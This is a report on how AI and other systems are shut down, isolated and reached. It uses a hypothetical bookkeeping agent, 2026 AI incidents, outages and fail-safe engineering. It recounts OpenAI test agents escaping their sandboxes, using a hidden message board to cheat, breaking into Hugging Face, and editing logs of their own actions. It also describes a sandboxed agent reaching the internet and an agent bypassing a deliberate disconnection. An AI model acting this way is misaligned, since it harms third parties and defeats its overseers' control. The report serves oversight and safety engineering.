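4. At 2:16 they remove the nightly 2 a.m. job. They then delete the scheduler's declarations for the agent program and the model. Termination signals go out to all 100 nodes, followed 30 seconds later by kill signals for anything still running.
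5. By 2:18, 97 nodes have reported that their programs have ended, but three at site B have not responded. The engineers leave those three on the scheduler's list and ask the cloud provider to force the servers off. The provider's software sends the command to their management controllers.
6. At 2:25 the provider confirms from the controllers that the three servers are off. The engineers turn off the setting that replaces missing servers, copy the disks they need for the investigation, and shut down the other 97.

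New payments stop at about 2:08, although some computation continues for much longer. The company doesn't have to cut power to a rack or a building. If it had started by powering off servers at site A, the scheduler would have tried to restart the lost programs at site B, and agents there could have kept paying invoices.

The company could act this quickly because it already knew where the agent was running and whom to contact. Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions to answer before ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. A government official acting from outside might have to find all this out during the emergency. The answers also depend on the incident. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a criminal who uses a commercial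 model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically while a system is confined to data centers. If it has spread widely across personal computers, they are unsure whether shutdown is feasible, and even finding the machines could be effectively impossible.

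### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A person or program also has to decide to stop the machine. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using an environment meant to be isolated. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged network activity there. Responders traced it to agents in one of the tests, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

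The activity continued, and after an internal software service failed late on July 4, responders found that agents had compromised it. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. On July 8 agents reached the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and began containing it the next day. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

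OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Automated monitors examine the models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders can end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

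In June, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. The new rule instead requires a pause unless responders have a strong reason to let the run continue. The June alert concerned real activity, so a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. Even with a deadline, however, a responder could still have dismissed the activity as normal for a hacking test.

If the notification and the decision each take the full thirty minutes, an agent can continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is a long time for software. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would terminate an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond within a short period. It is also developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task, so responders do not have to find each one separately. Axios quotes a more ambitious aim, "fully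 autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### Automatic stops and false alarms

An automatic shutdown system in a chemical plant typically compares a temperature or pressure with a fixed limit. Monitoring an AI system means judging whether a series of actions is harmful, which is much harder. Axios describes tests of Anthropic's monitoring from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which each of 40 simulated attacks went through ten trials. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them.

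A monitor can miss many attacks and still raise mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose the bookkeeping agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, of which one is harmful. A monitor that catches half of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms a day and one correct alarm every two days, so about 5% of its alarms will be real.

Whether to stop automatically depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm avoided by stopping immediately instead of waiting for a person, and C the cost of an unnecessary stop. An automatic stop is worthwhile on average when

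p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

If an immediate stop prevents a $5,000 fraudulent payment and wrongly ending a session costs $200, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that an alarm is real exceeds about 4%. The company should therefore let the monitor end sessions automatically, even though 19 out of 20 alarms will be false. If the monitor shut down the whole service and each mistake cost $20,000, the threshold would be 80%, and a person should check first. If the same fault could affect every client, a stop would prevent much more harm, and two similar alarms within a few minutes may justify stopping everything.

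These figures leave out how people respond to frequent false alarms. Employees who see ten a day may start dismissing them without looking, or raise the monitor's threshold until it catches very little. Someone who learns what sets off the monitor could deliberately trigger it to shut the service down. Both problems are easier to manage when the automatic action is small and easy to reverse, such as holding one payment.

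OpenAI's planned automatic termination applies to evaluations, where a false alarm mostly wastes computing time and delays a result. The same rule would be riskier for a service that customers depend on, especially if it stopped the agent halfway through a transaction. For such a service, an automatic system could hold new payments immediately and page someone to decide what else to stop.

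## Isolating a system that keeps running

Holding new payments blocks one kind of action but leaves the agent's other connections open. An operator can go further by isolating the machines while leaving them running. Most isolation stops only some traffic, often in just one direction, so an operator can believe a system is cut off when it is not.

### What each measure blocks

Suppose the bookkeeping company wants to isolate the 50 nodes at site B. These are the main options, some of which need the cloud provider's help.

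| Measure | What it blocks | Direction | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firewall rule | Connections that match the rule | In, out or both | Whatever the rules allow, and often connections that are already open |
| Separate network segment | Traffic with other segments, apart from listed exceptions | Both | Traffic among machines in the same segment |
| Withdrawn route | Data addressed to site B | In | Data leaving B, and traffic inside B |
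| Removed name record | Finding the service by its name | In | Anyone who already has its numeric address |
| One-way link (data diode) | Everything against the permitted direction | In or out, fixed by the hardware | Everything in the permitted direction |
| Air gap | All network traffic | Both | Removable drives and people |

A firewall is a device or program that checks each connection against a list of rules and either allows it or drops it. Many firewalls are set up mainly to keep intruders out, so they block connections that start outside and have looser rules for those that start inside. The agent's payment orders travel over connections opened by a node at B, so a rule against incoming connections would not stop them, and the firewall would let the bank's replies through as part of the same connections. The company has to block outgoing connections, preferably all except those to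 a short list of addresses. It should also check that list, since a machine at an allowed address may have further connections of its own.

A segment is a part of a network that exchanges traffic with other parts only through a gateway, which can filter that traffic. Some companies keep a quarantine segment ready, where a suspect machine can reach only the investigators' tools. If the bookkeeping company moves all 50 nodes into one such segment, the agents lose contact with the banks but can still pass records to each other. Preventing that requires additional rules for each node.

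Routers announce to neighboring routers which addresses they can deliver data to. When site B's network withdraws its announcement, other networks soon have no path to B. The nodes can still send data out, but no reply comes back. This prevents a bank payment, because the node and the bank's computer have to exchange several messages before the bank accepts an order, but it doesn't stop a message that needs no reply.

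Removing a name record is the weakest measure in the table. The record translates a service's name into a numeric address, and other computers keep copies of it for minutes or hours. Removing the bookkeeping service's record would not affect its payments, because the agent program looks up the bank's name, not the service's.

A data diode is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, commonly an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. Unlike a firewall, it cannot be reversed by changing a setting. A power plant can use one to send readings to an office network without letting anything back in. If a diode only lets data into an AI system, nobody outside receives the model's answers. If it only lets data out, people can read the answers and the logs, but they cannot send a shutdown command through the same link.

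### Reasons to leave the machines running

A server loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off. That memory may hold programs the agent has started, keys it has decrypted and messages it has not saved to disk. Investigators who isolate the server before shutting it down can copy all this, and may learn which other accounts they need to close.

Investigators have to copy evidence from a running system quickly, because the system can change it. The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents that escaped their tests in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents edited some logs of their own actions. METR and Redwood saw no successful edit to the records behind the transcripts. Logs are therefore most useful on a separate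 machine, where the system can add entries but cannot change existing ones.

Other services may also depend on the suspect machine. If a node at B holds the archive where clients look up old invoices, clients lose access to the archive when the company shuts the node down or cuts all its connections. Blocking only the node's connections to the banks keeps the archive available, which is an argument for selective isolation. However, the company then has to judge whether each connection it keeps is safe.

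The main drawback of isolation is that the computation continues. The agent can keep processing the invoices it already has, delete files, or store payment orders that go out as soon as the link returns. Engineers need to clear any stored orders before they reconnect the nodes. The scheduler may also treat 50 unreachable nodes as failed and start the same programs at site A.

Isolating a system can also cut off the operator's own access to it. An engineer who blocks all traffic to site B over the connection used to manage site B can no longer copy its memory, check whether the block worked or shut the nodes down. Before anyone applies the rule, the company needs a separate (out-of-band) connection or an exception for its management traffic. Some routers automatically undo a change unless an engineer confirms it within a few minutes. This is sensible during maintenance, but in an emergency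 it could reconnect the suspect system while everyone believes it is isolated.

### An air gap in daily use

Suppose the company keeps one model node in a locked room with no network connection, to test new versions of the agent on old invoices. Once a month a technician brings in software updates on a removable drive, along with any flaw or hidden program they contain. A digital signature can show who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is harmless. Skipping the updates leaves known flaws in place.

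The technician then takes the test results away on the same drive. In effect, this gives the node a slow, monthly connection to the outside. The company can reduce the risk by using separate media for each direction, destroying the incoming media after use and inspecting the outgoing media on another machine. It cannot avoid outgoing data altogether, because someone has to see the test results.

People also carry information across the gap. If the model recommends paying a supplier and an employee enters the payment on the bank's website, the money moves even though no data left the room over a network. An air gap offers no protection against a persuasive but wrong answer. However, a person has to carry out each outside action, which limits how fast the system can act and gives that person a chance to refuse. Someone who copies out 200 payment orders a day without reading them adds little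 protection.

An air gap also rules out remote shutdown, since the control path is itself a network connection. Somebody has to go to the machine.

### Isolation by design and in an emergency

Engineers who design isolation in advance can start with no connections and add only those the work requires. They can also test the isolation before the system runs and set up a separate control path for themselves. In an emergency, they start with a connected system and must remove connections under time pressure, often without a complete list. They may miss a connection and leave the system in contact with the outside, or cut one and disable a service somebody else needs. Emergency isolation also does nothing about data, credentials or programs that have already reached other machines.

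Isolation weakens over time, however. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI observes that gaps appear through human error, or through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. The company recommends that organizations use overlapping, independent controls and have their own AI agents continually try to break them.

The word "isolated" can also describe quite different arrangements. In OpenAI's research environment, some tasks had no internet access, while others had limited browsing. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called its test environment "highly isolated", although agents there could install software packages through an internal service. This arrangement was a deliberate compromise between security and usefulness, not an air gap. In a multistate letter of August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm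 that the environment was isolated.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The isolation failed, and OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The responders who investigated the June 27 alert also found the message board, but on-call staff let the evaluation run. The leaders who handled the July 4 outage still did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

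OpenAI already monitored the models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in the hacking tests that resumed on July 7, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had also disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

Greenblatt reports that from July 7 to 13, about 1,200 agents used a message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent about 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, a virtual computer closed off from the others, so the sandboxes had failed to isolate the agents from each other as well as from the internet. Ending one agent's session would have accomplished little, because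 the others could continue from what it had posted. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behavior, so most of what is known about OpenAI's safeguards and response comes from the company itself.

Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion. The company removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It then tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own servers.

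The agents behind the attack came from a developer's own safety tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but says the company did not know which model powered it. The disclosure suggests either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions, but neither was correct.

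Hugging Face had in effect isolated itself from the agents, but it could not stop them because they were running on OpenAI's side. From July 13 to 19, agents turned to OpenAI's own networks and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's responders traced an alert about unusual activity to the company's own hacking tests. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had found an OpenAI hostname in its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role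 on July 21.

By then Hugging Face had called the FBI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

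For about a week, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not stop the agents, while OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know they were its own. A faster shutdown command would not have helped during that week, because the two companies established whose system it was only by comparing stolen credentials. OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier, in June. It knew then that the agents were its own and that they were misusing its network, which was reason enough to stop the test without knowing about Hugging Face.

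Once OpenAI had made the connection, it could cut off network access faster than it could find everything that was running. On July 20 it blocked the hacking evaluation from running and, for a time, denied all outgoing network access to workloads in the affected research environment. By July 23 it had reports that every workload using the main model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. On July 25 it also stopped training and running models derived from the main one. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family, a little-used one that the earlier search had missed. These nine days are a good argument for isolating first when an operator has no complete list of what is running.

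California later sued OpenAI, alleging that it ignored or missed signs of escape while assuring the public of constant oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

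### A second failure in September

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the incident and announced stronger isolation and monitoring on August 18. AI labs still could not guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

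On September 20 the isolation failed again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent that was not allowed internet access reached a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. It sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France. OpenAI again paused training that involved tools on its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model behind this agent.

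This time OpenAI's own monitoring caught the agent, so nobody had to work out whose it was. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and someone took more than two hours to stop it by hand, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. OpenAI's new rule gives responders 30 minutes for the most severe alerts. The queries did little harm, but a two-hour delay could be serious in other cases. In July, after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

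## Why a system cannot reach the machines it depends on

Connections also fail by accident. Suppose an agent program at site A of the bookkeeping service requests its next hourly credential from the login service at site C and doesn't get one. Its current credential has 50 minutes left, so payments continue for now. Whether the program should wait, try again or call for help depends on what has gone wrong.

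### Causes and symptoms

| What has failed | What the program at A observes | What would tell it from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine at C (crash, power, cooling, damage) | No reply, or an instant refusal if the server is up but the login program has crashed | The power state of C's servers, or a phone call to the building |
| The route to C | No reply, or a router's message that C is unreachable | C still answers requests from site B |
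| The name lookup | An error before the program has sent C anything | C answers at its numeric address |
| Permission (expired or revoked credential, unpaid account) | A prompt, explicit refusal | Other programs' credentials still work, or the provider has sent a notice |
| Capacity | Slow replies, "too busy" errors, occasional successes | More requests succeed when traffic falls |
| Nothing, because someone cut the connection on purpose | Any of the above | The person who did it, or a record of the change |

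A server can crash on its own, but the trouble often starts with the building's power or cooling. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the main power feed to one of Google's London data centers. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google blamed the six-hour outage on the power failure and a misconfigured electrical controller. When cooling fails, the servers still work, but somebody has to switch them off before they overheat. Google did this in the Netherlands in July 2026, after a grid fault cut the power and then the cooling. ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* says that outage lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes. In May, lightning disrupted the cooling of Microsoft's West US 2 cloud region and caused a 22-hour outage, according to an independent tracker quoted in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*.

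A routing fault can make machines unreachable while they are still running. In February 2026, a cleanup program at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, read an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses that Cloudflare was announcing for its customers, and connections to those addresses timed out. According to Haranas, the outage was hard to diagnose because the affected companies might not have recognized Cloudflare as the source.

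A network partition is a fault that leaves machines running but unable to reach one another. It can cut some connections and leave others working. Site A may lose contact with site C while both can still reach site B and A can still reach the banks. Engineers at C then lose contact with A at the same moment that the programs at A lose contact with C, and the loss of contact alone is not enough to locate the problem from either side.

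A name lookup fault can make the ten agent program nodes at A fail one after another as their copies of the name record expire. Permission faults are easier to recognize because a refusal shows that the route and the name lookup work. If the company has not paid its bill, the warning was probably emailed to an accountant.

A deliberate cut in access produces the same symptoms as an accidental fault. A firewall can drop a program's requests without replying, which looks like a broken route, or reject them, which looks like a crash of the program at the other end. A revoked credential may get the same refusal as an expired one.

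Error messages can also point to the wrong cause. During an AWS outage in October 2025, customers trying to start virtual machines received "insufficient capacity" errors although the physical servers were intact. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region explains that the company's management software had lost contact with those servers and so could not assign them. AWS's support site also turned away legitimate customers because another system was returning invalid account data, which made a fault inside AWS look to them like a problem with their own accounts.

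### Why no timeout is long enough

Most programs set a timeout, a limit on how long they wait for a reply. Suppose the login service normally answers in a twentieth of a second and the agent program gives up after five seconds. If C is overloaded and takes eight seconds, the program treats C as failed, and the reply arrives three seconds later. A ten-second timeout would have been long enough for that reply, but not for one that took twelve seconds.

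A timeout could reliably detect a stopped machine if delays had a known limit. If every message arrived within one second and C always answered within two seconds of receiving a request, a reply would take at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 seconds, and a longer silence would prove that C had stopped. Delays on ordinary networks have no guaranteed limit. A message can wait in a queue or need sending again, and a busy server can pause for any length of time. A slow machine can take longer than any timeout the programmer picks, and until it answers, the sender can't distinguish it from one that is stopped or disconnected.

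The programmer therefore has to trade false alarms against slow detection. The service's 20 agent program nodes make a total of 480 credential requests a day. If one reply in 10,000 takes more than five seconds, a five-second timeout causes a false alarm about every three weeks. A one-minute timeout would cause far fewer, but each real failure would go unnoticed for a minute. Either timeout is fine if the program just retries the request. If the timeout makes site B take over site A's invoices, a false alarm can mean paying a supplier twice.

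### The two generals problem

Exchanging more messages doesn't remove the uncertainty. Computer scientists have known this since the 1970s from the two generals problem. Two armies are on opposite sides of a valley, with an enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by sending messengers across the valley, and the enemy may capture any of them.

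1. The eastern general sends a message proposing to attack at dawn. She can't safely attack yet, because the messenger may not have arrived.
2. The western general receives the message and sends a confirmation. Now he can't safely attack, because if the enemy captures his messenger, she will stay where she is.
3. She receives his confirmation and sends one of her own, but she doesn't know whether it will reach him. If it doesn't, he is still in the position he was in at step 2.
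4. Every further confirmation leaves its sender with the same doubt.

No exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack if messages can be lost. Suppose a plan did guarantee one, and take the version that needs the fewest messages to arrive. The sender of the last message can't find out whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must then attack without it too, or the plan would sometimes fail. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a plan with one message fewer would also work, which contradicts the assumption that this plan needed the fewest. Repeating the argument removes every message, until the western general has to attack without ever having heard the proposal.

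An engineer who wants to shut down a node at site B and move its tasks to site A has a similar problem. To avoid duplicate payments, the tasks should start at A only after the node has stopped. If the engineer sends the shutdown order and hears nothing, they can't tell whether the order got lost and the node is still running, or the node's controller switched it off and the acknowledgment got lost.

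Shutdown is easier than a joint attack in one respect. The node can stop as soon as the order arrives, without waiting to learn whether the engineer knows it arrived. The engineer can also safely repeat the order, since it has no effect on a node that is already off. But no exchange of messages can guarantee that the engineer will find out that the node has stopped.

Repeating a shutdown order helps a great deal when a link is merely unreliable. Suppose each message independently has an 80% chance of arriving, and the controller acknowledges every order it receives. Each attempt produces an acknowledgment 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The chance of hearing nothing after five attempts is 0.36⁵, or about 0.6%, and the chance that all five orders got lost is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. So if the engineer hears nothing after five attempts, the chance that the node is still running is only about 5% (0.03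 ÷ 0.6).

In a network partition, message losses are correlated. A broken cable that stops the first order also stops the next four, so the engineer learns little more from five unanswered orders than from one. The engineer then needs a path that avoids the cable, or a node that already has a rule for what to do when it receives no messages.

### Repair tools that failed with the network

A second path to a machine helps only if it still works after the fault that broke the first. In three large outages, engineers found that some of the tools they needed for the repair depended on what had failed.

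On October 4, 2021, a maintenance command meant to check the capacity of Facebook's backbone, the private network linking its data centers, disconnected all of them. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a bug had kept an auditing tool from blocking the command. Facebook's name servers give other computers the addresses of its sites. When they lose contact with the data centers, they withdraw the routes that other computers use to reach them, because losing contact usually means their own connection is faulty. This time they all lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their routes and became unreachable, although they were still running.

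Facebook's engineers could not get into the data centers over the normal network, and their out-of-band access was also down, for reasons Facebook does not explain. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages failed too, because they relied on the same name servers. The company sent people to the buildings, where strict physical security and tamper-resistant equipment slowed them down. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx of Cloudflare, records that the name facebook.com was unavailable for five and a half hours, from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC.

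The Canadian telecom company Rogers had an outage of about 26 hours in 2022, from 4:58 a.m. on July 8 to 7:00 a.m. on July 9. During an upgrade, its staff deleted a filter from some of its routers while tidying up their settings. Those routers flooded the core of the network with routing information, and the core routers crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian regulator. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk software lowered the rating after earlier phases went well. As a result, nobody had to test this change in a laboratory.

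The management network Rogers used to reach its equipment ran over the same core as its regular traffic, so both failed together. The operations center had no backup connection through another company. Staff relied on Rogers phones and could not easily call each other, so the company had to send them SIM cards from other carriers. Xona Partners found that engineers could not at first read the failed routers' error logs. It also found that they had made several changes that night and initially suspected the wrong one. At 6 a.m., more than an hour after the failure began, Rogers' technology chief was warning two rival companies about possible cyberattacks, although Rogers' own staff had caused the failure. Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause.

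Many customers' phones also failed to switch to another network for emergency calls. Rogers' radio masts were still working, so the phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other providers.

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with an error in the address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Several copies of one program update these records. One copy fell so far behind that it replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, just as another copy was deleting old sets. This left the record for the Northern Virginia region (us-east-1) empty. The disruption began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19. Engineers had to repair the record by hand and had restored it by 2:25 a.m. on October 20, but the systems that depended on it took until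 2:20 p.m. to recover, about 14 and a half hours after the disruption began.

Those systems included some of AWS's repair tools. Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes but had to fix internal tools before they could continue. Some customers could not sign in to the management console until 1:25 a.m., and none could open a support case until 2:40 a.m. The service that issues temporary credentials had errors for almost an hour and a half. The bookkeeping company's credentials last only an hour, so some of its agent programs could have lost access to the banks.

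Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but customers could have had trouble stopping them. AWS's management software has to check in with each physical server every few minutes, and the check-in needs the database. After a check-in lapsed, AWS could not change the state of the virtual machines on that server until it re-established contact. It did not regain contact with every server until 5:28 a.m., so a customer's order to stop a virtual machine might have waited for hours.

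### Drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, in retaliation for US and Israeli attacks on Iran. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Fortune (2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged buildings, disrupted power and in some cases led to water damage from firefighting.

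AWS's status posts, preserved in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), initially described a "localized power issue" in one of the UAE region's three availability zones, which are groups of data centers meant to fail independently. More than four hours later, AWS wrote that objects had struck a data center and started a fire, and that the fire department had shut off its power and generators. It did not mention drones until late the next day. At first, customers with servers in that building therefore had little way to tell that the fire department had cut the power deliberately because of physical damage, and the outage looked like an ordinary power failure.

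AWS designs its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and at first it did, but errors rose once a second zone failed. The web console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their servers also broke down. Servers already running in the third zone should have been unaffected, according to AWS, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region.

In Bahrain, damage to a second zone in April took the whole region offline. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that on September 15 AWS acknowledged it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then. According to the Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS began advising customers to move after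 the first Bahrain zone was damaged. For those who had not moved, a loss of contact that might have been temporary turned out after six months to be permanent.

### What a system can infer from lost contact

When the login service doesn't reply, the agent program at A has evidence only that it sent a request to an address and received nothing within a given time. This isn't enough to conclude that C is off or that the company has abandoned the service. The program also has no more authority than it had before.

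A system at site A that can't reach site C can narrow down the cause by checking what else responds. If it can't reach site B or the banks either, the trouble is probably near A. If B can still reach C, the fault is more likely in the link between A and C. These conclusions can be wrong. When Facebook became unreachable, Cloudflare's engineers first suspected their own name lookup service. Martinho and Strickx recall that the engineers named the incident "Facebook DNS lookup returning SERVFAIL" after the error they were seeing, so the name was still accurate when their first guess proved wrong.

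Many faults are brief, so the program should try again, but constant retrying can make an outage worse. During the Facebook outage, name lookup services around the world handled 30 times their usual number of queries, partly because apps and people kept trying. In the AWS outage, the management software had to contact so many servers again that its attempts expired before they finished. The expired attempts then went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart the software before it could catch up.

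Microsoft's email service had a similar problem on November 12, 2026. A hidden defect made its gateway servers freeze under heavy load. Microsoft (2026) says this was triggered by maintenance that had reduced capacity, combined with extra traffic from its Teams service and the North American daily peak. The system automatically sent the frozen servers' traffic to the remaining ones, which then froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. When engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. The disruption lasted nearly 24 hours, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for connecting to Microsoft 365 returned errors.

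Retries also did some good in that outage. Undelivered email waits in a queue while the system retries for a limited period. Microsoft extended that period from 24 to 48 hours and found no business messages permanently lost, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*.

The bookkeeping company can limit retries by making each program wait longer after every failure. A program that tries once a second makes 3,600 attempts in an hour. If it waits one second, then two, then four, up to five minutes, it makes about 19. Adding a small random delay keeps the 20 programs from all trying at the same moment.

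The program should report the failure too, preferably over a path that doesn't depend on C. "No reply from C since 2:10, but site B and the banks respond" is more useful than "C is down", which may be false. If the program can't send the report, it can save it for later.

An agent might instead look for another way to reach C. It could borrow a credential from a program at site B, or use a shell tool to relay its request through B's servers. A relay can help if the fault is in the route, but it achieves nothing if C has no power and adds to the traffic if C is overloaded. If the company has revoked A's credential or isolated A on purpose, either method bypasses a decision that the agent has no authority to overrule. The agent often can't tell which case it is in, because a deliberate cut can look like a fault.

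Engineers build backup routes into networks, and routers switch between them automatically. If the company has given the agent program a second address for the login service, using it is part of the design. Engineers who want to isolate site A then know to block both addresses, but they can't plan for a route that the agent has found by itself.

If A's credentials expire during the wait, a client's payroll may go out late, though the client can usually still pay through the bank's website. If an agent gets around a deliberate disconnection, it may go on paying fraudulent invoices while the engineers believe they have stopped it. Where even a short delay would be serious, the company should set up and test a backup route in advance.

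## What should happen when no command arrives

No matter how many backup routes the company sets up, it has to decide in advance what a machine does when no message gets through. The machine can be designed to run until it receives a command to stop, or to run only while it receives a signal to continue. If someone cuts the cable, the first design keeps running and the second stops.

### Stopping when the signal ends

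Process engineers call an automatic safety stop a trip. In a de-energize-to-trip design, loss of power or signal causes the trip. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of a valve actuator that power holds open against a spring. If the electricity, compressed air or control signal fails, the spring moves the actuator to its tripped position. An energize-to-trip design needs power and a working signal to stop the process. Perez notes that de-energize-to-trip is the dominant practice in process plants, although IEC 61511, the main standard for their automatic shutdown systems, does not require it.

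Railways adopted the same principle in the 19th century. Perez found it in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. A driver whose train set off a warning detonator on the rails had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat that as a danger signal.

The way components fail favors this design. Many trip circuits use relays, which are electrically operated switches. According to Foord and Howard's *Energise to trip?*, typically about 90% of relay failures leave the circuit open, so no current flows. In a de-energize-to-trip system, these failures cause an unnecessary stop, which somebody notices at once. In an energize-to-trip system, they prevent a stop, and nobody may notice until a stop is needed.

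Foord and Howard also describe sensor failures that look like normal readings in the control room, as when a trip responds to a high reading but a broken transmitter sends a low one. A monitor that watches an AI agent can fail in the same way, since a crashed monitor raises no alarms. The bookkeeping company can have its monitor send a regular "no problem found" message and treat a missing message as a fault.

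Some hazards need a protective action that uses power. HSE mentions emergency cooling and injecting an inhibitor, a chemical that slows a reaction. HSE's *Electrical power systems* advises that hazardous plants should fail to a safe state when they lose electricity, but accepts that some need electricity to stay safe. The train parked above Lac-Mégantic was in this position, because its air brakes needed a running locomotive. Foord and Howard conclude that such energize-to-trip systems can be made to work but are more complex and easier to get wrong.

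### Dead man's switches and watchdog timers

A dead man's switch stops a machine when an expected signal fails to arrive. The classic version is a pedal that a train driver has to hold down. If the driver collapses and releases it, the brakes apply.

In January 2003 a train driver had a cardiac arrest near Waterfall, New South Wales, and his train derailed at high speed, killing seven people. According to Research Data Australia's summary, the official inquiry found that the weight of his legs had kept the dead man's pedal in position after he collapsed. The pedal was meant to check that the driver was alert, but it detected only pressure. Some European systems also require the driver to release the pedal briefly every 30 seconds or so, which an unconscious driver can't do.

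American locomotives have a related device called an alerter. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2013), it works like this:

1. A timer starts. Its length in seconds is 2,400 divided by the train's speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds.
2. If the engineer moves the throttle, sounds the horn or uses certain other controls, the timer starts again. There is also a reset button.
3. If the timer runs out, an alarm sounds. Newer locomotives show a warning light at least five seconds earlier.
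4. If the engineer still does nothing, the brakes apply.

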